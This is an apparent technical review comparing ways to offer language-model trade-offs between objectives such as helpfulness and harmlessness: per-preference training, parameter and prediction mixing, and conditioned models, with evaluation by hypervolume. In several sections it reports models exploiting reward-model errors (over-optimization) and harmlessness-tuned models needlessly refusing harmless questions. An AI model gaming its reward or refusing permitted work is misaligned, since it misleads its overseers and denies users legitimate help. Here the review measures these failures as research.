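# Mixing Models at Inference Time versus Training for Each Preference: Which Gives the Better Trade-offs

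## Rewards, preferences and the four ways to offer a range of trade-offs

Multi-objective alignment is the area of language-model research that deals with conflicting goals, or objectives. For example, a chatbot should be both helpful and harmless, and a summary should be both short and faithful to the original. People disagree about how much each objective should count, so a developer who wants to serve many of them has to offer a range of trade-offs. One way is to train for these trade-offs, either with a separate model for each or with a single model that takes the desired trade-off as part of its input. The other is to train one model per objective and mix those models when a query arrives. Mixing needs much less training, but the mixtures themselves are not trained, and it is an open question how much worse they are, if at all.

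### How a reward shapes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Training on a large body of text, and then on example answers, produces a model that writes competently. To train it further towards what people like, developers need a measure of quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked hired labelers which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better. They used 64,832 such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The reward model is trained to score the response people preferred higher than the other. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. A response that scores one point more than its rival should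 win about 73% of human comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then tunes the model, which writes responses for the reward model to score. An algorithm (usually PPO) adjusts the tuned model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples.

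A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained against it for long enough produces responses that the reward model scores too highly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, tuned a language model against the first and scored its responses with the second. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model's scores were higher than the second's.

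Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. This charge is the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps that output close to the kind of text the reward model saw in its own training.

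The exact solution, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use in their proofs in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, shows how much β matters. At the optimum, the probability of a response is its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. One extra point of reward therefore makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 0.2. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty had no effect at that size, while Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used 0.2 in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Their reward models differ, so the two values are not strictly comparable. Some experiments replace reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same balance of reward and KL penalty but learns directly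 from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Why one reward does not suit everyone

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgements separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A reward model that learned mainly from one set did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it tended to give the higher score to the response that the other objective ranked lower.

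The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness then appeared in the tuned models. Early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because "I can't answer that" already earns a very good harmlessness score, and refusing is easier to learn than being useful. They partly fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training, which meant the developer chose a single balance for all users. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object to fixing the trade-off before training because it leaves the decision with engineers and hides it from users.

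Shi and colleagues' scores show the same pull at a smaller scale. They tuned three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each for a single objective, to make three "experts", then scored every expert on all three objectives.

| Expert for | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Humour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| Harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

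Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness and humour, which are fairly compatible with each other. Part of this conflict may come more from reply length than from values. The commonly used humour scorer favours brief, casual replies, as Lee and colleagues point out, and the helpfulness scorer favours thorough ones.

Not every pair of objectives conflicts. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often two objectives favour different responses in HelpSteer, a dataset that people scored by hand. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in about 3% of response pairs, compared with 77% for helpfulness and concision. When they trained models for helpfulness and correctness together, both scores rose at every balance they tried, so a user would gain little from being able to adjust that balance. Bai and colleagues found that their larger reward models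 did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and depended less on the proportions of the two in the training data. Some of the conflict that small models show may therefore shrink as models get larger.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

When there are several objectives, a model's reward vector lists its average score on each one. The helpfulness expert above has the reward vector (1.91, −1.15, −0.44). A user's preference vector lists how much they care about each objective, in non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A user with the preference vector (0.8, 0.2) over helpfulness and harmlessness cares four times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness. The usual way to combine the two vectors is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by its preference and adds the results. For a user who splits evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, the weighted sum is 0.38 for Shi and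 colleagues' helpfulness expert and 0.395 for their harmlessness expert. That user has almost no reason to prefer either model, and would presumably like a third that is decent at both.

Some comparisons need no preference vector. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates, so improving on any of them on one objective means doing worse on another. The following example uses five made-up models.

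| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | yes |
| B | 7 | 6 | yes |
| C | 3 | 8 | yes |
| D | 6 | 5 | no, B is better on both |
| E | 3 | 7 | no, C ties on helpfulness and wins on harmlessness |

No user should pick D or E, whatever the preference vector. Among the other three, the weighted sum is highest for A at (0.9, 0.1), B at (0.5, 0.5) and C at (0.1, 0.9). Fronts of some shapes also contain points that never have the highest weighted sum for any preference vector, which is a limit of weighted sums. E is off the front only because C is in the list. B does not dominate E, since E is more harmless.

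That dependence on what else is in the list matters for real models. Rame and colleagues note that the true front of a language model is unknown, because better data or a better algorithm could always push it outwards. A "front" in a published plot is the best set of results that one method reached under one training procedure. Experimenters compare methods by comparing these sets, keeping everything else as equal as they can.

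### Four ways to produce a front

Per-preference training is the most literal approach. The developer fixes a preference vector, such as (0.7, 0.3), tunes the starting model on the weighted sum of the rewards as if it were a single reward, then starts again for (0.6, 0.4), and so on. With reinforcement learning, this is usually called MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback). MODPO, a variant of DPO, does the same without reinforcement learning. Every run produces a complete model to store. When a query arrives, the system picks the model whose preference vector is nearest to the user's and runs it normally. Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in preference can change the best solution a good deal, so the grid of preference vectors has to be fine, and each point on it requires another training run.

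Parameter mixing trains only one expert per objective. All the experts must share an architecture and start from the same model. The developer stores the experts and averages their parameters, using the preference vector as weights. For (0.7, 0.3), each parameter of the served model is 0.7 times the first expert's value plus 0.3 times the second's. Rame and colleagues call the results rewarded soups. The averaged model runs as fast as a single model, and no training is needed after the experts exist. Averaging is not guaranteed to work, since a network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters. Rame and colleagues attribute its success to the shared start, which keeps the experts close enough after tuning that the models between them are good too.

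Prediction mixing runs the same experts side by side on each query without changing their parameters. At each step, every expert gives a probability for each candidate token. The system raises each probability to the power of that expert's preference, multiplies the results together and picks the token with the highest product. It adds that token to the text, which all the experts use in the next step. Shi and colleagues, who call the method multi-objective decoding (MOD), based the rule on the exact solution, which contains exp(reward/β). The experts need a common vocabulary but not a common architecture, and Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model with two of 13 billion. The drawback is that every expert has to stay in memory and run for every token.

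A conditioned model learns to take the balance as an input. Lee and colleagues put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of each training prompt, vary the numbers from prompt to prompt, and score each response by the matching weighted sum of rewards. Other methods include Rewards-in-Context, which writes target reward values into the prompt, and Panacea, which feeds the preference vector into the network's layers. The developer stores one model, and the user's preference vector goes in with the query. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. At full helpfulness it listed deer, ducks, elk and bear. At an even split it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence, and at full harmlessness it refused to answer.

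Per-preference training and conditioning both optimize the intermediate trade-offs directly. The two kinds of mixing instead build them from experts by a rule, and the theory behind each rule holds only under simplifying assumptions, such as that the experts are near the optimum. Comparing the approaches therefore requires measuring how close mixed experts come to the fronts of models trained for those trade-offs, and how much training mixing saves relative to the memory and computation it may add later. Both matter, since a slightly worse front may be acceptable if it avoids dozens of training runs.

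### The tasks that most experiments share

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. HH-RLHF is a public collection of dialogues and comparisons that began with Bai and colleagues' work; Lee and colleagues' version has 161,000 training examples and 8,500 test examples. BeaverTails contains human judgements about safety in question answering. TL;DR is Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization task. Experiments on the dialogue data usually pair helpfulness with either harmlessness or humour, and some use all three. Those on Reddit pair summary quality with faithfulness, meaning that the summary adds nothing the post does not state.

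The Reddit pair is a weak test of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues found that its two reward models score responses almost independently of each other, so there is little trade-off between them. A good result on this pair is evidence that a method raises scores, but only slight evidence that it balances them.

The models in these studies are small. Lee and colleagues and Shi and colleagues mostly tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Rame and colleagues used its predecessor at the same size. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which compares per-preference training, parameter mixing and prediction mixing on a related safety dataset, also uses a 7-billion-parameter base model, Alpaca. The models that score the responses are often even smaller. In their dialogue experiments, both Shi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" with two reward models built on GPT-2 large,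 a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters, and "humour" with a classifier that sorts text into funny and not funny. The fronts on these tasks are based on those models' scores and might look different if people judged the responses.

For two objectives, experimenters usually query each method at eleven preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They average the scores over held-out prompts (2,000 in Shi and colleagues' dialogue and summary experiments) and plot one point per preference vector. Where two methods' fronts cross or nearly touch, readers cannot rank them by eye, so many papers report a single number such as the hypervolume, the area of results that a front dominates.

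## Measuring the quality of a front

Eleven preference vectors, spaced 0.1 apart, are enough to draw a front for two objectives, but the same spacing gives 66 vectors for three. *Bone Soups* by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a study of parameter mixing, uses 66. Lee and colleagues used only 13, covering the corners, the edges and a few interior points.

Some of a method's points may be dominated by its other points and so not belong on its front. When Xie and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context on summarization, five of its eleven points were dominated. At those five preference vectors, users would have done better on both objectives by requesting a different vector. None of parameter mixing's eleven points were dominated.

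### Hypervolume

The most common way to turn a front into one number is hypervolume. It goes back to Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele, who used it in the late 1990s to compare evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. The experimenter picks a reference point r that is worse than every result on every objective. Each result s then marks out a box, with r at its lower corner and s at its upper corner. Hypervolume is the volume that all the boxes cover together, counting any overlap once:

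HV(S) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, s], over all results s in S

With two objectives the boxes are rectangles and their union looks like a staircase. If the front's points, ordered by the first objective, are (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and r = (x₀, y₀), the area is

HV = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × (yᵢ − y₀)

*Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) says hypervolume is appealing because it can be computed without knowing the true front and because it agrees with dominance. If one front lies outside another everywhere, it has the larger hypervolume from any valid reference point. The choice of reference point can therefore change a ranking only when two fronts cross, but that is when readers most need a number to compare them.

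A made-up example shows how this happens. Front A has the results (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1). Front B has only (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5), each strong on one objective and weak on the other, with nothing in between. From the reference point (0, 0), A covers an area of 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 11, and B covers 0.5 × 5 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 4.75.

| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
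| (0, 0) | 11 | 4.75 |
| (−5, −5) | 76 | 79.75 |

Moving the reference point out by d on both objectives adds the same d × d square to each front's hypervolume. It also adds two strips of width d, whose lengths are the front's best scores on each objective. The two lengths add up to 8 for A and 10 for B. A's hypervolume becomes d² + 8d + 11 and B's becomes d² + 10d + 4.75, so B overtakes A once d exceeds 3.125. The further away the reference point is, the more the ranking depends on the extremes of the fronts rather than the middle.

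The optimization literature has several examples too, which treat low scores as good and so put the reference point above the results. In *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), one set of solutions loses to another 11 to 19 with the reference point at (6, 6) but wins 96 to 94 with it at (11, 11). In *Dominance Move* (2017), one set leads 44 to 40 with the reference point at (11, 9) but trails 48 to 49 with it at (10, 11). The 2020 review recommends choosing the point to suit whoever will use the results. Someone who cares about the extremes should place it a full range beyond the worst values on the front. A developer whose users mostly want a balance has reason to keep it close, since front B offers those users nothing.

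### What the reference point does to published numbers

For each objective, Lee and colleagues set the reference point at the lowest score that any method reached at any preference vector, minus a tenth of the range. This is reasonable, but it makes every method's hypervolume depend on which other methods are in the comparison. For fronts A and B, the rule puts the reference point at (0.05, 0.05), and A easily beats B. Adding a third method that always scores (−4, −4) should not affect the comparison, because it is worse than everything else. But it moves the reference point to (−4.9, −4.9), and B then beats A by 77.8 to 74.2. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) also uses a margin of a tenth but takes the minimum and the range from non-dominated results only, which would keep the third method from affecting the reference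 point.

A result that is worse than the reference point on even one objective adds nothing to the hypervolume. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses the untuned model as the reference point and multiplies each tuned model's improvements over it. A model specialized in rendering text raised its accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 but got a hypervolume of 0.00, because its image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32. This measure suits a developer who will not accept any regression, but for anyone else it ignores a large gain because of two tiny losses.

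Hypervolume also depends on the number of points evaluated. Suppose two methods both reach the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which has an area of 0.5 beneath it. A method evaluated at eleven evenly spaced points gets a hypervolume of 0.45, while one evaluated at three gets 0.25. This affects comparisons of mixing with training, since each extra point requires a whole training run with per-preference training, but only generating and scoring more responses with mixing. In the question-answering experiments of Xie and colleagues, which used T5-large, a smaller and older model than Llama 2, the fronts from per-preference training have two or three points and those from parameter mixing have ten or eleven. For completeness against relevance, the hypervolume is 0.61 for per-preference training and 0.82 for parameter mixing. Some of that difference probably comes from the number of points.

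For these reasons, comparing hypervolumes across papers is nearly meaningless. For rewarded soups on helpfulness and harmlessness, with Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues report 1.06 and Lee and colleagues report 8.79. The prompts were different, and the reference points almost certainly were too. Even within one paper, differences smaller than the variation between training runs are weak evidence that one method is better. On summarization, for example, Lee and colleagues report a hypervolume of 1.478 for MAESTRO, their conditioned model, over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.111. They report 1.470 for Bone Soup, Xie and colleagues' variant of parameter mixing in which each expert trains on a blend of rewards.

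The scale of the rewards also affects hypervolume. Multiplying one reward by ten multiplies every hypervolume by ten but doesn't change the ranking, provided the reference point moves with it. A nonlinear change of scale can alter the ranking. For humour and faithfulness, Lee and colleagues use a classifier's raw output (its logit) instead of the probability it implies. Logits of 0, 2 and 4 are evenly spaced, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so a method that is strong at the top of the range looks much better in logits than in probabilities.

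A weighted sum is even more fragile, because a reward whose range is six times as wide as another's moves the sum six times as much at the same preference weight. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three scorers that guide a model as it writes. The typical spread of scores among the candidate continuations was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. They calculated that equal weights would have given honesty about 9% of the influence instead of 33%.

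### Whether users get the balance they asked for

Hypervolume depends on which results exist, not on which preference vector produced them. A method could give its most harmless answers to the users who asked for the most helpful ones and still have a perfect hypervolume. Several other measures take the preference vector into account, and most of them start from the weighted sum s(w) = w · r(w), where r(w) is the reward vector the method delivers when a user asks for preference vector w.

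- The inner product score is the average of s(w) over the grid.
- The worst-served return is the lowest s(w) on the grid.
- The best-to-worst gap is the highest s(w) minus the lowest.
- Controllability is the share of pairs of preference vectors for which the results move in the right order, meaning that whichever vector puts more on an objective also scores higher on it, for every objective.
- Spacing is the standard deviation of the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, and a low value means that the points are evenly spread.

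The table applies these measures to three made-up methods, each queried at (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). One returns the points of front A in the right order, one returns them in reverse, and one returns (3, 3) for every query.

| Measure | Right order | Reversed | Ignores the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Inner product | 3.67 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Worst-served return | 3 | 1 | 3 |
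| Best-to-worst gap | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Controllability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spacing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method that ignores users' preferences has the best gap of the three. Lee and colleagues warn about this and interpret the gap only alongside the worst-served return and the front itself. The gap and the worst-served return have another weakness, because they compare returns across preference vectors and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the first reward raises the return at (1, 0) by 10 and leaves the return at (0, 1) unchanged, which can change both the gap and which preference counts as worst served. The same shift changes every method's inner product by an equal amount, so the methods' ranking on that measure stays the same.

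Low spacing does not always mean a better front either. Xie and colleagues point out that a better front is often wider, with larger distances between its points, and they use spacing only to separate methods that are otherwise close. Karmakar and colleagues also caution that the low spacing in their own results is not necessarily good. Their method has the most even spacing of the six tested (0.002) and the largest hypervolume (0.580), but its scores barely move when the preference vector changes. The correlation between requested preference and achieved score was 0.21, which was not statistically significant with only seven preference vectors. A single result that scores well on every objective can fill most of the hypervolume without offering users any choice. Their untuned model, which takes no account of preferences, had a hypervolume of 0.495, against 0.506 for parameter mixing.

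### When the measures disagree

Lee and colleagues' summarization results show how much the choice of measure can matter. They averaged five training runs of each method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used small reward models to score summary quality and faithfulness. Panacea, Rewards-in-Context and MAESTRO are all conditioned models.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served return | Best-to-worst gap |
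|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soup | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

A different method does best on each of the four measures. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume and the highest inner product. Its return at its best-served preference (its worst-served return plus its gap) is about 2.52, and the next highest is Bone Soup's, at 2.07. So Panacea serves some users very well and others worse than any rival does, which the average doesn't show. Rewards-in-Context has a fairly high hypervolume and nearly the lowest inner product, which would be expected if it often gave good results for the wrong preference vectors.

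In Xie and colleagues' summarization test, which used a different pair of reward models, Rewards-in-Context scored highest on both hypervolume (1.23) and inner product (2.03). Its controllability was only 0.82, while parameter mixing, prediction mixing and Bone Soup all scored 1.00, so a developer who planned to give users a slider might reasonably prefer one of those three.

### How far to trust the reward models

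All of these measures assume the reward models' scores are accurate. Xie and colleagues report that the GPT-2 reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness pick the response people preferred in 72.6% and 73.7% of test comparisons, respectively. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, and training a model against a reward model tends to produce outputs that exploit those systematic errors.

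This is called over-optimization. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures it as the gap between the score from the reward model used in training and the score from one not used in training. Bai and colleagues' split-data experiment worked on the same principle. With several objectives, one reward model may also be easier to exploit than another, stretching the front towards that objective on the plot without any gain for users. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) attributes part of the problem to rewards having different bounds. To address this, it computes a separate front for each prompt and excludes samples that fail a test of perceptual quality, however high their rewards.

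Lee and colleagues checked their comparison by rescoring each method's existing responses with one new reward model per objective. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both dialogue datasets. The front of Rewards-in-Context, which had done respectably under the original scorers, fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues think this is because Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce particular values of particular reward models, and so depends on those models more than the other methods do. The check is a good one, but MAESTRO is their own method, and new reward models can share the old ones' biases. One likely shared bias is toward longer replies. People tend to prefer them and reward models learn that preference, so many evaluations now control for length.

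The re-scoring also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness scorer. On HH-RLHF, models asked to lean towards harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals high, but the new one scored them low. As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives. BeaverTails did not show the problem, because its prompts are harmful and refusing is usually the right answer, so Lee and colleagues treat it as the cleaner test. Many other comparisons draw their fronts on HH-RLHF with the same scorer, so needless refusals may account for much of the harmless end of those fronts.

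Instead of the small reward models, Karmakar and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter language model to grade each response on nine criteria, and they recorded refusals separately from safety. Prediction mixing was the safest of their six methods, scoring 0.991 out of 1, but it refused 66.6% of prompts, compared with 29.9% for the untuned model, and had the lowest quality score, 0.348. Parameter mixing had a similar problem when the preference was entirely for harmlessness, with a safety score of 0.998 and a quality score of 0.408. Both would look excellent on a plot of harmlessness alone. The grader's scores varied more between passes for subjective qualities than for safety. Karmakar and colleagues also used a single family of graders, and Xie and colleagues say that nobody checked their results by hand.

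### How much front there is to find

A front can be short because the method is weak or because the two objectives hardly conflict. To tell these cases apart, Lee and colleagues took responses from a model tuned for neither objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. Two unrelated reward models would agree 50% of the time, and lower agreement means the objectives conflict.

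| Dataset | Objectives | Same ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality (second scorer), faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

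When two scorers are nearly independent, some responses score well on both, and training can move towards them whatever the preference vector. The possible results then cluster near the best corner of the plot. This is roughly what happened with the last pair in the table. MAESTRO gave almost identical responses at every preference vector, so its front was a single point, and even per-preference training spread out only slightly. When training a separate model for each preference cannot produce a range of trade-offs, the cause is more likely to be the objectives than the method.

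Rank agreement is only a rough guide, however. It is almost the same for the two summarization pairs, but MAESTRO's results varied a good deal on one and not at all on the other. It also measures agreement between the scorers, not between the underlying values. A harmlessness scorer that favours refusals will disagree with a helpfulness scorer more often than people's judgements of harm and help would disagree with each other.

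Comparing a method's front with the true one requires an artificial problem. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) uses synthetic datasets with two known reward functions, so the best possible trade-offs are known exactly. Existing alignment methods consistently fell short of these trade-offs, while the paper's own constrained-optimization method came close. Relative measures such as hypervolume would have ranked the existing methods without showing that all of them had room to improve.

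## Training a separate model for each preference

Since the true Pareto front of a language model is unknown, researchers usually compare methods that need less compute with per-preference training. This comparison is fair only if the trained models are good, because a weak baseline makes mixing look better than it is.

### MORLHF step by step

The developer first fits one reward model per objective. *MetaAligner* (2024) uses MORLHF as a baseline and fits each reward model, a GPT-2 large, to half of the training data. The starting model is the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, tuned further on the highest-ranked responses.

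The developer then fixes a preference vector, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and training repeats four steps.

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. Each reward model scores every response, and the system takes the weighted sum. A response that scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.
3. The system subtracts the KL penalty, which for a single response is β × log(π/π_ref). If the model now makes the response 7.4 times as likely as the starting model did, the logarithm is 2. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, which leaves 0.9.
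4. PPO updates the model on these totals.

When the scores stop improving, the developer saves the model, returns to the starting model and trains it with the next preference vector, reusing only the reward models. *MetaAligner* gave every objective the same preference weight, so its MORLHF baseline is a single point.

### MODPO: the same target without reinforcement learning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced MODPO to avoid the reinforcement learning step, which is unstable and takes a lot of compute. Like DPO, MODPO rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the model. If a tuned model is optimal, the reward for a response equals β × log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so a language model can also serve as a reward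 model. DPO adjusts the model until its implied rewards predict which responses people chose.

When the model is optimal for a preference vector (w₁, w₂), the implied reward is the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. People's comparisons on the first objective depend only on r₁, so Zhou and colleagues solve for r₁ and use that to predict the comparisons. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

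loss = −log σ( (β/w₁) × [L(y⁺) − L(y⁻)] − (w₂/w₁) × [r₂(y⁺) − r₂(y⁻)] )

where L(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability of being preferred. The second term is the margin. It comes from a reward model for the other objective, which the developer fits once and reuses for every preference vector. With w₁ = 1 the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

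Suppose w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, and response A is one point more helpful than response B but two points less harmless. Plain DPO on helpfulness would multiply A's odds against B under the starting model by about 7.4. In MODPO the margin is −2, so the loss is already fairly low before A's odds rise. The optimum is a log-ratio gap of −1, which multiplies the starting odds by about 0.37. The weighted sum of the two reward differences gives the same answer, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and dividing by β gives −1.

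The margin also causes problems when w₁ is small. At (0.2, 0.8), the loss multiplies the second reward and any error in it by four, and at w₁ = 0 the formula is undefined. Zhou and colleagues get around this in their safety experiments by using a language model tuned with DPO on harmlessness as the harmlessness reward model. That model also serves as the (0, 1) end of the front.

### How MODPO compared with MORLHF and parameter mixing

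For the safety task, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 10,000 BeaverTails examples at six preference vectors. In one setting, two released reward models relabelled the data and later scored the results, so the experimenters knew the exact target. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's with β at 0.1 and at 0.5. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning quickly learn to refuse. MODPO also had the better front in a second setting, which used the original human comparisons, with GPT-4 judging harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness.

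The second task was answering questions from a given text with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Zhou and colleagues paired overall preference with relevance, factuality or completeness and trained models at four preference vectors for each pair. MODPO beat MORLHF on all three pairs, most clearly on relevance and factuality. The reward models for those two give +1 or −1 to each piece of a sentence, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these abrupt scores make reinforcement learning noisier. They used the same reward models for training and evaluation, so the trained models may have over-optimized those rewards. Some models trained with a low weight on overall quality copied passages from the source text.

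| Task | Method | Models per front | GPU hours per model | GPU hours per front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | MODPO | 6 | 4.0 | 24 |
| Safety | MORLHF | 6 | 13.8 | 83 |
| Question answering | MODPO | 4 | 9.4 | 38 |
| Question answering | MORLHF | 4 | 34.0 | 136 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Parameter mixing needs only two models for the safety task. Zhou and colleagues don't report its GPU hours, but they say a MODPO run takes about as much compute as a DPO run, which suggests about eight GPU hours in total. On that estimate, parameter mixing used about a third as much compute as MODPO, but the mixed models did consistently worse at both values of β.

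These results come from MODPO's inventors, and a later comparison was less favorable. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which introduces a rival method, found that MODPO covered the Pareto front poorly, apparently because the objective supplying the comparisons dominated training. It also links weighted-sum training to collapsed text when objectives conflict.

### Why people treat this front as an oracle

Per-preference training maximizes w · r − β × KL over all models the developer could train. A model made by averaging experts' parameters is one of those models, so it can't score higher on that quantity than a perfect training run. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the standard reinforcement learning result that, under certain conditions, the achievable average rewards form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every point on its front is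 then the best result for some weighted sum. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) claims only that trying all the weighted sums covers a significant part of the front.

The guarantee applies only to perfect training runs and to the penalized score, but published fronts usually plot rewards alone. A method that moves further from the starting model can therefore score higher on every reward and appear to beat the oracle. Prediction mixing can also beat the oracle because it runs several networks at once, and a single network the size of each of them may be unable to match their combined output.

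Real runs also fall short of the optimum, as existing methods did in the synthetic tests of *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. Reward scales cause part of the shortfall. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the update for a weighted sum, which multiplies the old probability of an action by exp(Σ αₖQₖ/η). Here αₖ is the preference for objective k, Qₖ is the action's raw score on that objective, and η sets the step size. Because the scores are raw, the objective with the widest range can dominate, and the run may converge to the trade-off for a different preference. Rescaling the rewards fixes this at the start of training, but the spread of scores changes as the model changes.

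### When one objective's gains undo another's

Training on several objectives can improve some and damage others, even when every reward is on a scale from 0 to 1. Lu and Jiang (2026) call this cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They say an objective suffers interference if its score falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its observed range, while at least one other objective keeps improving.

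They tested nine ways of combining objectives on six main datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the central experiment, they trained a model to solve maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely. Simple rules score each response, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the results. The table shows the test scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base after 315 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

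| Trained for | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three equally | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

With all three objectives, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 early on, then fell to 0.359 as the responses got shorter, compared with 0.535 for the accuracy-only run. This is not necessarily a failure of training, because the average of the three scores is higher for the combined run (0.77) than for the accuracy-only run (0.68). A user who cared equally about all three might be satisfied. The averages are only roughly comparable, since a response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average so far in its own run, so the target tightens as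 responses shrink.

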